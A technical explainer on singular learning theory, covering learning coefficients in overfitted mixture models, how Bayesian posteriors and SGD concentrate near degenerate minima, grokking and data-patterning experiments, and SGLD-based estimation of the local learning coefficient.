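| 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 3/4 | 11/20 | 11/20 | 1 |

A prior on the means can also change the order. If its density vanishes like (μ₁ − μ₂)² when the means are equal, the merged value rises to 1/2 + 3/4 = 5/4, which is above the emptied value for a flat prior on the weight. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* notes that priors which vanish at singular points can raise λ above half the number of parameters. This happens on the emptied line when α > 2.

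For α > 1/2, the prior also determines how the volume of nearly optimal parameters is spread along the merged line. At a given weight a, the largest nearly optimal gap δ is proportional to 1/√(a(1 − a)). Multiplying this by the prior density gives a density proportional to a^(α−3/2)(1 − a)^(α−3/2), which is a Beta(α − ½, α − ½) distribution. Under a flat prior (α = 1), about 41% of the volume has one of the two weights below 0.1, compared with 20% of the prior's mass.

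### The theorem on overfitted mixtures

Rousseau and Mengersen, in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models* (2011), prove that the same threshold governs the posterior for large samples. Their theorem covers mixtures of H distributions with p parameters each, when the true distribution needs only H₀ < H of them. It has five conditions:

1. The posterior concentrates on densities within about √(log N / N) of the true density, where distance is the integral of the absolute difference.
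2. The density of each mixture component is three times differentiable in its parameters and has an invertible Fisher information matrix. Certain moments of its derivatives are finite, and the true parameters are not on the edge of their range.
3. For some region of parameters away from the true ones, the ratios of the corresponding densities to the true density have finite fourth moments.
4. The densities and their first and second derivatives do not cancel. In particular, second-order changes from merged mixture components cannot offset each other.
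5. The prior on the parameters is continuous and positive. The prior on the weights is a product of powers w_j^(α_j − 1), multiplied by a function that stays between two positive constants.

Every Dirichlet prior, the extension of the Beta prior to more than two weights, satisfies the fifth condition. Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022) show in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* that the Pitman–Yor multinomial prior, a more flexible relative of the Dirichlet, cannot satisfy it, even in a special case where the density has a closed form.

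If every α_j is below p/2, the total weight of the H − H₀ extra mixture components is less than N^(−1/2+e) for every e > 0, with posterior probability tending to 1. If every α_j is above p/2, the extra components merge with needed ones and keep substantial weight. The second result is less precise because, in the published version, which Alamichel and colleagues restate, the lower bound on the extra weight may shrink like a power of 1/log N.

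The proof compares the prior mass of two kinds of neighbourhood. Emptying needs extra weights of order N^(−1/2). Merging lets the extra parameters stray by N^(−1/4), provided that their weighted average stays within N^(−1/2) of the true value. The masses shrink like N to the power of minus

When a mixture of H components fits a distribution that needs only H₀, the local learning coefficient depends on how the fit makes the extra components redundant. It is ½(pH₀ + H₀ − 1 + sum of the extra α_j) if their weights go to zero, and ½(pH₀ + H₀ − 1 + p(H − H₀)/2) if they merge with the needed components. Here p is the number of parameters in each component, and the α_j are the Dirichlet prior's parameters for the weights.

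With two Gaussians fitted to one true Gaussian and p = 1, these exponents are (1 + α)/2 and 3/4, which are the local coefficients of the two lines. In general, an emptied mixture component adds α_j/2 to the exponent and a merged one adds p/4, so the two are equal at the threshold α_j = p/2. Rousseau and Mengersen call the first bracket an effective dimension.

They recommend small α_j because merging does not determine which mixture components coincide or how they share the weight. For models with p at most 2, they suggest α_j = 1/2, but when p = 1 this is exactly the threshold, which the theorem does not cover.

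### At the threshold

For α_j = p/2, Rousseau and Mengersen conjecture that the posterior has no stable limit, but elsewhere they expect that the extra mixture component might still empty eventually. The local calculation for two Gaussians fitted to one supports the second view. At α = 1/2, the volume is distributed over the weight a in proportion to 1/a, so the range from a/2 to a holds the same volume for every small a, down to about N^(−1/2). As N grows, most of the volume therefore moves towards the meeting point, but the share with a above any fixed level falls only like 1/log N.

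This emptying is much slower than in the first part of the theorem. For example, only about a fifth of the volume has an extra weight below N^(−0.4), whereas for α < 1/2 the share tends to 1. *A fast non-reversible sampler for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) includes α = 1/2 among the cases that empty at the fast rate, which goes beyond the theorem and conflicts with this calculation. The discrepancy does not affect its experiments with 1,000 observations from one Gaussian, which use α = 1 and α = 0.1.

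Rousseau and Mengersen also ran simulations that fitted two Gaussians, with α = 1, to samples of up to 5,000 observations from a single Gaussian. When only the mean of each fitted Gaussian was unknown, α was above the threshold of p/2, and the weights stayed unstable as the sample grew, although the means approached the true value. When the mean and variance were both unknown, α equalled the threshold, and the weights differed widely between datasets. When each Gaussian had more than two parameters, α was below the threshold, and one of the two Gaussians was effectively empty.

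### Small weights and the number of clusters

A mixture component whose weight tends to zero can still account for observations. Alamichel and colleagues distinguish the number of mixture components from the number of clusters, meaning components that account for at least one observation. They prove that, under a fixed Dirichlet prior and mild conditions on the data, the posterior probability of any given number of clusters below H does not tend to 1, so the posterior fails to identify the true number.

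The emptied Gaussian typically has a weight of about N^(−1/2), so it still accounts for roughly √N observations. It accounts for none only if its weight is about 1/N or less, and the prior mass below a given weight a is proportional to a^α. The posterior probability of a single cluster therefore falls like (N^(−1)/N^(−1/2))^α = N^(−α/2). For α = 0.1, this probability halves only when the sample grows about a million-fold, so in practice a small α can make the cluster count look correct.

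Alamichel and colleagues recommend processing posterior samples with an algorithm that Guha, Ho and Nguyen published in 2021. The algorithm first merges mixture components whose parameters are very close, then removes those with very small weights and gives their weight to the nearest remaining component. The number of remaining components converges to the true number, whether the extra components had merged or emptied.

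## Where on the set of minima does the Bayesian posterior concentrate?

As the number of observations n grows, the Bayesian posterior concentrates on the most degenerate minima. The share of the posterior near minima with a higher λ shrinks like a power of n. Among minima with the lowest λ, the share near those with a lower m shrinks only like a power of log n, so slowly that much of the posterior can still be near them after a trillion observations. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, doesn't always lead to the minima where the posterior concentrates.

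### From volume to posterior mass

The posterior density at w is proportional to the prior density φ(w) times the probability that w gives to the data. On average, the log of that probability is lower than under the truth by nK(w). We can therefore start with the weight e^(−nK) and bring in the randomness of the data later. Before normalisation, the mass of a region U is

Z(U) = ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over U.

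Let V(t) be the volume, weighted by the prior, of the part of U where K is below t. Grouping points by their value of K, as we did for ζ(s), turns the integral into ∫ e^(−nt) dV(t), which equals n ∫ V(t) e^(−nt) dt up to an exponentially small term. If we insert the volume law and put t = u/n, the factor t^λ supplies n^(−λ) and the logarithm becomes log n − log u, so

Z(U) ~ c · Γ(λ + 1) · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1),

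where Γ is the gamma function. The pair (λ, m) is that of the most degenerate minimum inside U, because its neighbourhood dominates the volume. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, derive the same formula, including the gamma factor, for a physical system at temperature 1/n.

Only parameters with K of order 1/n contribute much, so collecting more data is like lowering the tolerance ε. The free energy of the region, −log Z(U), is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant, and the region with the lower free energy has more mass. For two regions,

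Z(U₁)/Z(U₂) ~ C · n^(λ₂−λ₁) · (log n)^(m₁−m₂).

In the two-layer linear network with 2×2 matrices and a zero true function, λ is 2 at minima where one matrix is invertible and 3/2 at the others. The posterior mass of a region where one matrix is invertible, relative to a region where neither is, therefore falls like n^(−1/2), so a hundred times as much data cuts this ratio by a factor of ten. Between a zero-output tanh unit and a duplicate one, λ differs by only 1/4, and the same increase in data changes the ratio by a factor of about 3.2. If two regions have the same λ and m, the ratio of their masses approaches a constant as n grows.

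### The product loss

For K = w₁²w₂² with a flat prior on the square [−1, 1]², we can do the integral almost exactly. The total mass is

√(π/n) · (log n + 1.96),

where 1.96 is Euler's constant plus 2 log 2, and the error is negligible for large n. To get the mass of the central square, where both |w₁| and |w₂| are at most a, we can rescale it to full size. This multiplies areas by 1/a² and replaces n by na⁴, so the central square has mass √(π/n) · (log n − 4 log(1/a) + 1.96). The share of the posterior outside it is therefore

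4 log(1/a) / (log n + 1.96),

as long as na⁴ is well above 1.

For a = 0.1, the share outside is 58% at n = 10⁶ and still 31% at n = 10¹². Over that range, the ratio of the mass outside to the mass inside falls by a factor of about 3, whereas a gap of 1/2 in λ would have cut it by a factor of 1,000. Getting the share outside below 10% would take about 10³⁹ observations. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) also reports logarithmically slow convergence in a toy model with multiplicity 2.

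The central square that holds half of the posterior has a half-width of about 0.78·n^(−1/8), which is 0.14 at n = 10⁶ and 0.025 at n = 10¹². The posterior concentrates at the crossing as n grows, but halving the square's width takes 256 times as much data.

### The density along a stratum

The pair (λ, m) doesn't say how the posterior spreads over a stratum where it is constant. At Morse–Bott points we can find out with a Gaussian integral. Let c be the codimension and H(w) the c×c matrix of second derivatives of K in the directions perpendicular to the zero-loss set. Integrating e^(−nK) over those directions gives approximately

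(2π/n)^(c/2) · φ(w) / √(det H(w)).

The power of n is the same everywhere on the stratum, so after normalisation the limiting density, per unit of length or area along the set, is the prior density divided by √(det H). Flatter parts of the set get more mass, but only by a constant factor. *Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of limit when the minima form a smooth compact set. The finite-temperature part of its error bound shrinks like the square root of the temperature, or n^(−1/2) in our notation, so the limit is a good approximation at much smaller n here than at a crossing.

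Take the curve ab = 1, the minima of K = (ab − 1)². The second derivative across the curve is 2(a² + b²), so with a flat prior the density per unit length is proportional to 1/√(a² + b²). At a = 10 it is about a seventh of its value at a = 1. The curve also gets longer per doubling of a, however, and the two effects cancel: the stretch from a = 1 to a = 2 has the same mass as the stretch from 2 to 4. (This has to be so, because rescaling the two weights changes neither K nor areas.)

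On the horizontal axis of the product loss, the second derivative across the axis is 2w₁², so the limiting density is proportional to 1/|w₁|. If we include the constants and integrate along the four half-axes from distance a to 1, we get √(π/n) · 4 log(1/a), the mass we found outside the central square.

This sum diverges as a goes to zero, which produces the logarithm in the total mass. The density 1/|w₁| is valid only down to a distance of about n^(−1/4) from the origin, where the strip of nearly optimal parameters around each axis is as wide as that distance. Stopping the sum there gives 4 log(n^(1/4)) = log n, the leading term of the total.

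Larsson proves that a limiting density exists on every stratum, not only at Morse–Bott points, provided that we stay away from more degenerate strata. How fast this density grows near such a stratum depends on which part of the pair changes there. The loss K = w₁²w₂⁴ shows two of the possibilities:

- On the axis w₁ = 0, where λ = 1/2, the density is proportional to 1/w₂². It diverges faster than 1/|w₂| because λ drops to 1/4 at the origin.
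- On the axis w₂ = 0, where λ = 1/4, the density is proportional to 1/√|w₁|. It still goes to infinity at the origin, but its integral is finite because the pair doesn't change there.

The product loss is the borderline case between them, where λ stays the same and m rises.

### What the training data change

A real posterior depends on the training loss L_n, the average loss over the n observations, and not on K. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, writes the difference as

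L_n(w) − L_n(w₀) = K(w) − √(K(w)/n) · ξ_n(w),

where w₀ is a minimum of the population loss and ξ_n is a random fluctuation of order one. The second term looks small, but the posterior multiplies both terms by n, and where nK is of order one, so is the random term. More data therefore never makes it negligible. On the zero-loss set itself, the formula for ξ_n reads 0/0. Watanabe gets around this by resolving the singularities of K, since in the resolved coordinates ξ_n is well defined and converges to a Gaussian process.

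The free energy of the whole model is then

F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + χ_n,

up to terms that vanish as n grows. The random quantity χ_n stays of order one, so the data change the constant in front of a posterior mass but not its powers of n and log n. The same expansion holds for a region. When we compare regions around minima that compute the same function, the first term cancels exactly, because these minima have the same training loss on every dataset.

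In the product network, we can calculate the effect of χ_n. Let the true function be zero, with noise of variance 1 and inputs with mean square 2, so that K = w₁²w₂². The training loss depends only on w₁w₂ and is lowest on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = ŝ, where ŝ is the least-squares estimate of the product. The hyperbola misses the crossing unless ŝ is exactly zero, but the posterior still concentrates near the crossing because ŝ is only of order n^(−1/2).

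The percentages above are for ŝ = 0. If ŝ is two standard errors from zero, the 1.96 in the formula for the share becomes about −0.35. The share outside the central square then rises from 58% to 68% at n = 10⁶, and from 31% to 34% at n = 10¹².

Watanabe's expansion requires the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio to be at most a constant multiple of K. This always holds if the model can represent the true distribution. It can fail if the model can't and two different distributions in the model fit equally well. Their training losses then differ by chance, typically by about n^(−1/2), and the log posterior multiplies this difference by n. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020), this gives the free energy a term of order √n, which grows faster than λ log n, so chance variation in the sample can affect where the posterior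 concentrates more than degeneracy does.

The free energy expansion applies at large n, but *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) tests it at ordinary sample sizes, using a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions. The network's weight vectors form a pentagon at one critical point, where λ = 7, and a hexagon at another, where λ = 8.5 but the loss is lower. The expansion predicts that the posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at about n = 600, and the paper's posterior samples switched somewhere between n = 600 and n = 700. This supports the expansion when one critical point has lower loss and the other has lower λ, but it doesn't test minima with equal loss.

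### SGD with idealised noise

SGD estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, which adds noise to each step. If this noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction and at every point, SGD with small steps behaves like a Langevin diffusion, whose long-run density is proportional to e^(−L/T). Wang and Zhu give the temperature T as half the learning rate times the noise variance. This density has the form of a posterior with 1/T in place of n, so the mass ratios above would also describe where SGD spends its time in the long run.

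Larsson works out how such a diffusion moves along the zero-loss set at very low temperature. On an axis of the product loss, the density 1/|w₁| produces a drift of −1/w₁, which pulls the parameter towards the crossing more strongly as it gets closer. In the limit, the parameter reaches the crossing and stays there. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, a parameter that starts on the axis w₁ = 0 drifts to the more degenerate axis, then stays on that axis and moves along it, passing freely through the origin. Larsson's argument for these examples is heuristic, and no one has yet proved in general that the diffusion converges to the proposed limit.

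The diffusion also escapes from the neighborhood of the crossing at any temperature above zero. If walls keep it inside the square [−1, 1]² and T = 10⁻⁶, it spends 58% of its time outside the central square [−0.1, 0.1]². The posterior at n = 10⁶ puts the same share of its mass there.

Wang and Zhu treat a different case, in which the zero-loss set has two separate parts with a barrier of height h between them. Under conditions on the barrier, the mean time to cross from one part to the other is proportional to

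T^(λ−d/2) · (log(1/T))^(m−1) · e^(h/T),

where λ and m describe the part that the diffusion is leaving. If the two parts differ by 1/2 in λ, then at T = 10⁻⁴ the diffusion stays about 100 times as long in the more degenerate one, up to a constant. But the factor e^(h/T) can make both times far longer than any training run, and then the starting point matters more than either coefficient.

### SGD with its own noise

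Real SGD noise is not equally strong everywhere, and this can change which minima SGD prefers. The one-unit network is simple enough to show it exactly. For an example with input x and label y, squared error and learning rate η, let g = x(y − w₁w₂x). One step of SGD adds ηg·w₂ to w₁ and ηg·w₁ to w₂. If we square the new weights and subtract, the cross terms cancel, and

new (w₁² − w₂²) = (1 − η²g²) · old (w₁² − w₂²).

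So with a small learning rate, every example that the network gets wrong makes the two weights more equal in size.

Where SGD ends up depends on whether the labels are noisy. If the true function is zero and every step uses a fresh noisy example, the errors persist even at the minima, and SGD drifts along the axes to the crossing, the only point on them where the weights have equal size. With η = 0.01 and the noise and inputs as before, w₁² − w₂² halves about every 3,500 steps. If the labels have no noise, all errors are zero on the axes, so SGD stops at the first minimum it reaches, which need not be the crossing.

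If the true function is x, the minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and noisy labels push SGD towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The posterior doesn't concentrate at these points, because λ is 1/2 along the whole curve and a flat prior gives every doubling of w₁ the same posterior mass. SGD favours weights of equal size, which happen to give the most degenerate minimum when the true function is zero. Its movement towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1) fits a theorem that Li, Wang and Arora proved in 2022 and that Larsson recounts, which says that SGD near a smooth set of Morse–Bott minima tends towards the flatter ones. These two points are the flattest minima on the curve.

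Experiments on larger networks are suggestive but indirect. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different settings of SGD. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of λ, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. However, the runs also differed in test accuracy, so they had learned different functions, and we can't tell from them whether SGD moves towards lower λ among parameters that compute the same function.

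There is also direct evidence that training can fail to follow the posterior. The posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD do so. They conclude that there is "no necessary relation" between transitions in the posterior and transitions in SGD, since the regions may be far apart or have a high barrier between them. They do conjecture that whenever SGD moves from one region to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size.

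Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether changes in free energy predict how long a transition takes. Of 500 small networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked, meaning they began to generalise long after memorising the training data. How long this took was only weakly related to the change in free energy. In 60 runs of the toy model that Chen and colleagues studied, even whether the relationship was positive or negative depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

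An older argument for interpreting SGD as Bayesian models it as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a diffusion in a quadratic potential. *Almost Bayesian* points out that this requires the loss to be quadratic around its minima, which is false at the degenerate minima of neural networks. λ is most informative at these degenerate minima.

Many researchers now make a weaker assumption. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, treats the neighbourhood of each parameter on the training path as a separate Bayesian model. The local learning coefficient then describes the loss around the parameter that SGD found, regardless of why SGD found it.

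## What can be concluded when two networks compute the same function but differ in the coefficient?

Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same error on every test set, whatever their local learning coefficients (λ). But more parameters near the network with the lower λ have almost as low a loss. This difference matters only when something changes the weights, such as noise, further training or a draw from the posterior.

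### Which inputs the networks agree on

Two networks can agree on all inputs, on all inputs that the data distribution produces, or only on the training examples. The condition K(w) = 0 requires agreement only on inputs from the data distribution. If those inputs fill an interval, tanh networks that agree on them agree everywhere, because the networks are analytic functions. For ReLU networks, two parameter settings in the same zero-loss set can give different outputs on inputs that never occur in the data. For example, a unit that computes a·max(0, x − 1.5) outputs 0 on data between 0 and 1, but a/2 at x = 2.

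Agreement on the training examples is a still weaker condition. If we treat those examples as the whole distribution, K is the training loss minus its minimum. The zero-loss set then includes parameters for every function that fits the examples, so two points in it with different λ may also have very different test errors. Both the grokking and patterning experiments described below involve this kind of comparison.

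### Bits, and averages over the posterior

Furman and Lau measure complexity by the number of bits needed to specify the set of nearly optimal parameters. By this measure, a typical zero-output minimum of the two-unit tanh network (λ = 3/2) takes about 6.6 more bits than a duplicate (λ = 5/4) at ε = 10⁻⁸, up to a constant.

Watanabe's theory also links λ to generalisation, through an error term λ/n. It is easy to misread this term as the error of the network at w. That network computes the true function, so its excess loss is zero. The error comes from averaging over the posterior around w, which we can see by leaving out the randomness of the data. The average of K near w is then minus the derivative, with respect to n, of the log of the unnormalised posterior mass there. Since that mass is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), this gives

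average K ≈ λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n).

With 1,000 observations, the average excess loss is about 0.00125 around a duplicate and 0.0015 around a typical zero-output minimum. The excess loss at both minima is exactly zero.

Real data also shift the posterior, which adds to the error. If we predict with one parameter drawn from the posterior, the expected excess loss is about (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation. In a regular model, λ and ν are both d/2. If we instead average the predictions over the posterior, the expected excess loss is about λ/n. Comparing λ at different minima therefore ranks the expected losses of posterior averages near them, but it can misrank single draws because ν may also differ.

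### The coefficient depends on the parametrisation

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) calls it a type error to say that a function has a low coefficient, since its λ can be high in one architecture and low in another. Skalse mainly disputes the idea that a preference for low λ explains why neural networks generalise. That explanation would require low λ to go with simple functions, which the theory does not guarantee.

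Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes

θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The rules for calculating λ give the same value for every polynomial that fits the single data point (1, 1), contrary to Skalse's claim that x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler ones. On that data point, K is the squared error at x = 1. The output there changes at a constant rate with θ₁, so λ is 1/2 at every minimum. If we instead take each polynomial in turn as the true function, with inputs at five or more values of x, K is comparable to the sum of five squared coefficient errors. Each contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial. Only the multiplicity varies. Its highest value is 11 for the constant function 1 and 7 for x⁴, so the simpler function is slightly more degenerate.

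A smaller example illustrates Skalse's point. Let the output be (1 + θ³)x². The zero function, at θ = −1, has λ = 1/2. The function x², at θ = 0, has λ = 1/6, because K is comparable to θ⁶ near that point. If the output is instead c·x², with c as the parameter, both functions have λ = 1/2. The two models compute the same functions, but the map c = 1 + θ³ has no analytic inverse near θ = 0, so replacing c with θ can change λ there.

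In the discussion below the essay, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, agreed that such models can exist. Murfet replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct parameter in a given model, and is not meant to measure the complexity of the function itself, such as the length of the shortest program that computes it. Murfet also agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks generalise well on natural data. Skalse expected low λ to go with simplicity in neural networks, but thought that this needed a separate argument.

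### Memorising and generalising networks

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) uses λ to compare two ways of fitting the same training data. The network is trained to add two numbers modulo a prime p, and has 2p inputs, p outputs and H hidden units that square their input. It first memorises the training pairs and much later starts to get unseen pairs right. The memorising and generalising solutions both have almost no training loss, so they agree closely on the training pairs, but they compute different functions.

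The paper describes grokking as a move from a solution with higher λ to one with lower λ, and derives a formula for each λ.

- For the memorising solution, they freeze the hidden weights at their random starting values. The loss is then quadratic in the output weights, and λ is half the rank. If H is above 2p − 1 and well below p², λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pH/2.
- For a typical generalising solution, they count 3p weights per hidden unit and subtract one for the rescaling symmetry, so λ = H(3p − 1)/2.

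At equal width, these formulas give the generalising solution a higher coefficient than the memorising one. For p = 53 and H = 1,024, the size Cullen and colleagues use in their main experiment, the memorising coefficient is between 2,782.5 and 27,136, and the generalising coefficient is 80,896. They note that H should be replaced by the number of distinct units in use if the solution needs fewer than H. With that correction, the generalising coefficient is certainly lower if the generalising network uses at most 35 distinct units, and certainly higher if it uses more than 343.

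The comparison has two further problems. The memorising formula treats the hidden weights as frozen, so it does not give the coefficient of the full network. The generalising formula counts too many directions for this task. There are only 53² possible inputs with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 numbers in total, so λ at a Morse–Bott point is at most half that, 74,438.5, which is less than the formula gives.

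The measurements support the proposed order better than the formulas do. Cullen and colleagues trained the network with 100 random seeds and estimated λ from the training data alone. The estimate peaked after the network had memorised the data, then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs rose. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of total curvature, peaked at about the same time. After generalisation was complete, the trace rose again while the estimated λ kept falling, so the two do not measure the same thing.

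The two solutions differ in test error because they give different answers on unseen pairs. Even if λ is lower at the generalising solution, this does not cause its better test error in the way the λ/n term might suggest. A difference in λ can, however, help explain why the posterior puts more weight on one of two solutions that fit the training data equally well.

### Choosing an algorithm by changing the data

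In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to use this preference to control what a network learns. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in a wrong order. Two rules therefore fit all the training examples: Nested, which checks the order, and Equal-Count, which only compares the totals. The rules give opposite answers on the missing strings, so accuracy on those strings shows which rule a network has learned.

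Because the posterior favours the lower λ at equal loss, Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise λ for one rule and not for the other. Using 30 trained networks, they estimated how much giving an example more weight would change λ in networks that followed each rule. Two types of string stood out:

- "almost nested" strings, which would be correct without an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end
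- "almost equal" strings, whose totals differ by one extra pair and in which closing parentheses tend to run ahead of opening ones

They generated more strings of each type, added them to the training data, and trained 100 new networks on each version.

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured change in λ | Mean accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
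| More "almost nested" strings | raise λ for Nested | rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | raise λ for Equal-Count | fell for both, mostly for Nested | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings in the data, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With more "almost equal" strings, more networks learned Nested, as intended, but λ fell instead of rising. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for their linear approximation.

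The fall is hard to explain as a change in the exact coefficient. Suppose a network fits every example perfectly. Giving existing examples different positive weights changes K only by bounded factors, so λ stays the same. Adding examples that the network also fits adds a nonnegative term to K, so λ can rise but not fall. The measured fall must therefore come from the finite tolerance of the estimate, from sampling error, or from networks that were not exact minima.

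The retraining results show that examples on which both rules agree can determine which rule a network learns. They are weaker evidence that λ is the reason, because the added strings may also change how quickly SGD learns each rule, and because Wang and Murfet acknowledge that a match between SGD and the posterior is still a hypothesis.

### Programs that give the same answers

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) studies λ for programs, where it is clearer what an algorithm is. The programs are Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A universal machine runs each program by looking up its rules, and each lookup has some probability of returning a wrong entry. These probabilities are the parameters, and a program run without errors is a point where they are all zero. K is comparable to the average squared probability of a wrong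 answer.

Murfet and Troiani's main example is a program that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. It has six rules, one for each combination of the symbol it reads (A, B or blank) and its state (accept or reject). Each rule allows five wrong entries, so there are 30 parameters. They tested the program for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. For 24 of the 30 parameters, a single wrong lookup never changes the answer.

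This gives bounds on λ. Each of the other six error probabilities must be at most about √ε to keep K below ε, so λ is at least 3. For the 24, changing the answer takes at least two errors, so it is enough for each probability to be at most about ε^(1/4). The volume of parameters with K below ε is therefore at least of order ε^(6/2 + 24/4), so λ is at most 9. If every single error could change some answer, λ would be 15.

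Murfet and Troiani also give a second program that erases letters as it moves along the tape but, given enough time, accepts the same strings of As and Bs. They analyse only one error in both programs, a wrong next state after reading an A. When only that error can occur, λ is 1/2 for each program. Different algorithms can therefore have the same λ in a given direction, but this comparison does not establish whether their full coefficients differ.

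The values also depend on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani describe one that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running it. Errors inside the skipped part then have no effect, so λ carries no information about that part's structure. As with Skalse's polynomials, the coefficient depends on both the program and how it is run.

### Idle parameters

A network may have a lower λ only because more of its parameters have no effect on the loss, in which case the lower λ reveals little about the algorithm. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the simplest case: if each parameter either contributes a squared term to the loss or has no effect, λ is half the number of parameters that contribute. When Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated λ for a modular addition network in *Investigating the learning coefficient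 of modular addition*, a reader asked how many of the network's degenerate directions were dead neurons.

The two-unit tanh network supports this objection. If we delete the zero-output unit, or merge the duplicates by adding their output weights, we get the same one-unit network, with λ = 1. The difference of 1/4 in λ comes entirely from the redundant unit. In Murfet and Troiani's program, 10 of the 24 parameters belong to two rules that it never uses when there are no errors.

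Different algorithms can also have the same coefficient, as the separate families of weights in Graziani's polynomial network do without any redundant units.

One reply is that idle parameters are informative, because a simpler algorithm leaves more of them. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* makes this argument about ordinary programs. There are almost 2^1000 ways to pad a 1,000-bit program to 2,000 bits with code that never runs, so short programs have many more equivalents of a given length than long ones do. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) similarly shows that a program's length bounds its λ. This reply works when one solution needs fewer parameters than another, but it does not explain the tanh example, where both solutions need exactly one unit.

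The objection is weaker when it rests on symmetries that every parameter shares, such as the rescaling of hidden units. These symmetries lower λ at typical points everywhere, so they cannot explain why it differs between two such points. In AXRP's *31* (2024), a podcast interview, Murfet also distinguishes these generic symmetries from those that only some parameters have.

The strongest counterexamples are parameters that a program uses but whose errors it can correct. *Simple versus Short* shows that an entry of a program adds at most 1/(2(k + 1)) to λ if the program still gives the right answer after k wrong readings of that entry. For example, suppose that each reading is wrong with a small probability w:

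| How the program uses the entry | Probability of a wrong answer | K is comparable to | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reads it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads it once | w | w² | 1/2 |
| Reads it three times and takes the majority | about 3w² | w⁴ | 1/4 |

The program that takes a majority vote uses the entry more often than the program that reads it once, but the entry adds less to the local learning coefficient λ in the majority-vote program. Counting idle parameters would not reveal this difference.

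Error correction may not always lower the λ of a whole program, because the rules that carry out the vote have their own parameters, and errors in those matter too. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Murfet and Troiani point out that nothing can correct an error in the last step, when the machine writes its final state. They therefore prove their general bound only for a chosen set of errors. If a program can correct any C errors among d′ parameters, and no other parameters can contain errors, then λ is at most d′/(2(C + 1)).

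Removing redundant units and recalculating λ can show whether the difference comes from those units or from how the other parameters interact. In the tanh example, the difference disappears after the removal, so it came from the redundant units.

Growth of λ with width is, by itself, a less reliable test. Cullen and colleagues found that the estimated λ of their trained networks grew in proportion to H, and concluded that a wider network is not just a smaller one with redundant units added. But adding redundant units can also make λ grow linearly, since a unit with zero output weights and its own incoming weights normally adds p/2. The slope is more informative, because it should be about p/2 if the extra units are redundant and about 3p/2 if the network uses all of them.

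## Can samplers tell nearby points with different coefficients apart?

A sampler can tell two neighbouring minima apart only if its chain stays near the starting point and runs long enough to explore the region around it. These requirements conflict most at highly degenerate minima, where the usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), tends to underestimate λ. Tests on linear networks show that estimates can track the true λ, but these tests compare minima of different networks, which is easier than distinguishing neighbouring minima of the same network.

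### The estimator

Because the average of K under a density proportional to e^(−NK) is about λ/N, we can estimate λ by measuring the average excess loss near a minimum and multiplying it by N. Lau and colleagues turn this into a procedure for a network with n training examples and training loss L_n:

1. Choose the minimum w* and set β = 1/log n.
2. Define a density over the parameters proportional to exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²). The first term gives a tempered posterior, which weakens the influence of the data by the factor β. The second is a Gaussian pull of strength γ towards w*.
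3. Start at w* and repeat the SGLD update w ← w − (η/2)·[nβ·g + γ(w − w*)] + √η·z. Here η is the step size, g is the gradient of the average loss on a random minibatch, and z is a vector of standard normal noise.
4. Discard the early steps and average the minibatch losses over the rest.
5. The estimate is nβ times the difference between this average and L_n(w*).

For K = w² and a weak pull, the average of K is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, as it should be.

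Tempering reduces the effect of chance in the training data. At β = 1, the random part of the log posterior is as large as the part that comes from K. At β = 1/log n, the chain visits parameters where K is about log n times larger. There, the part from K is about √log n times as large as the random part, or 3.7 times for a million examples.

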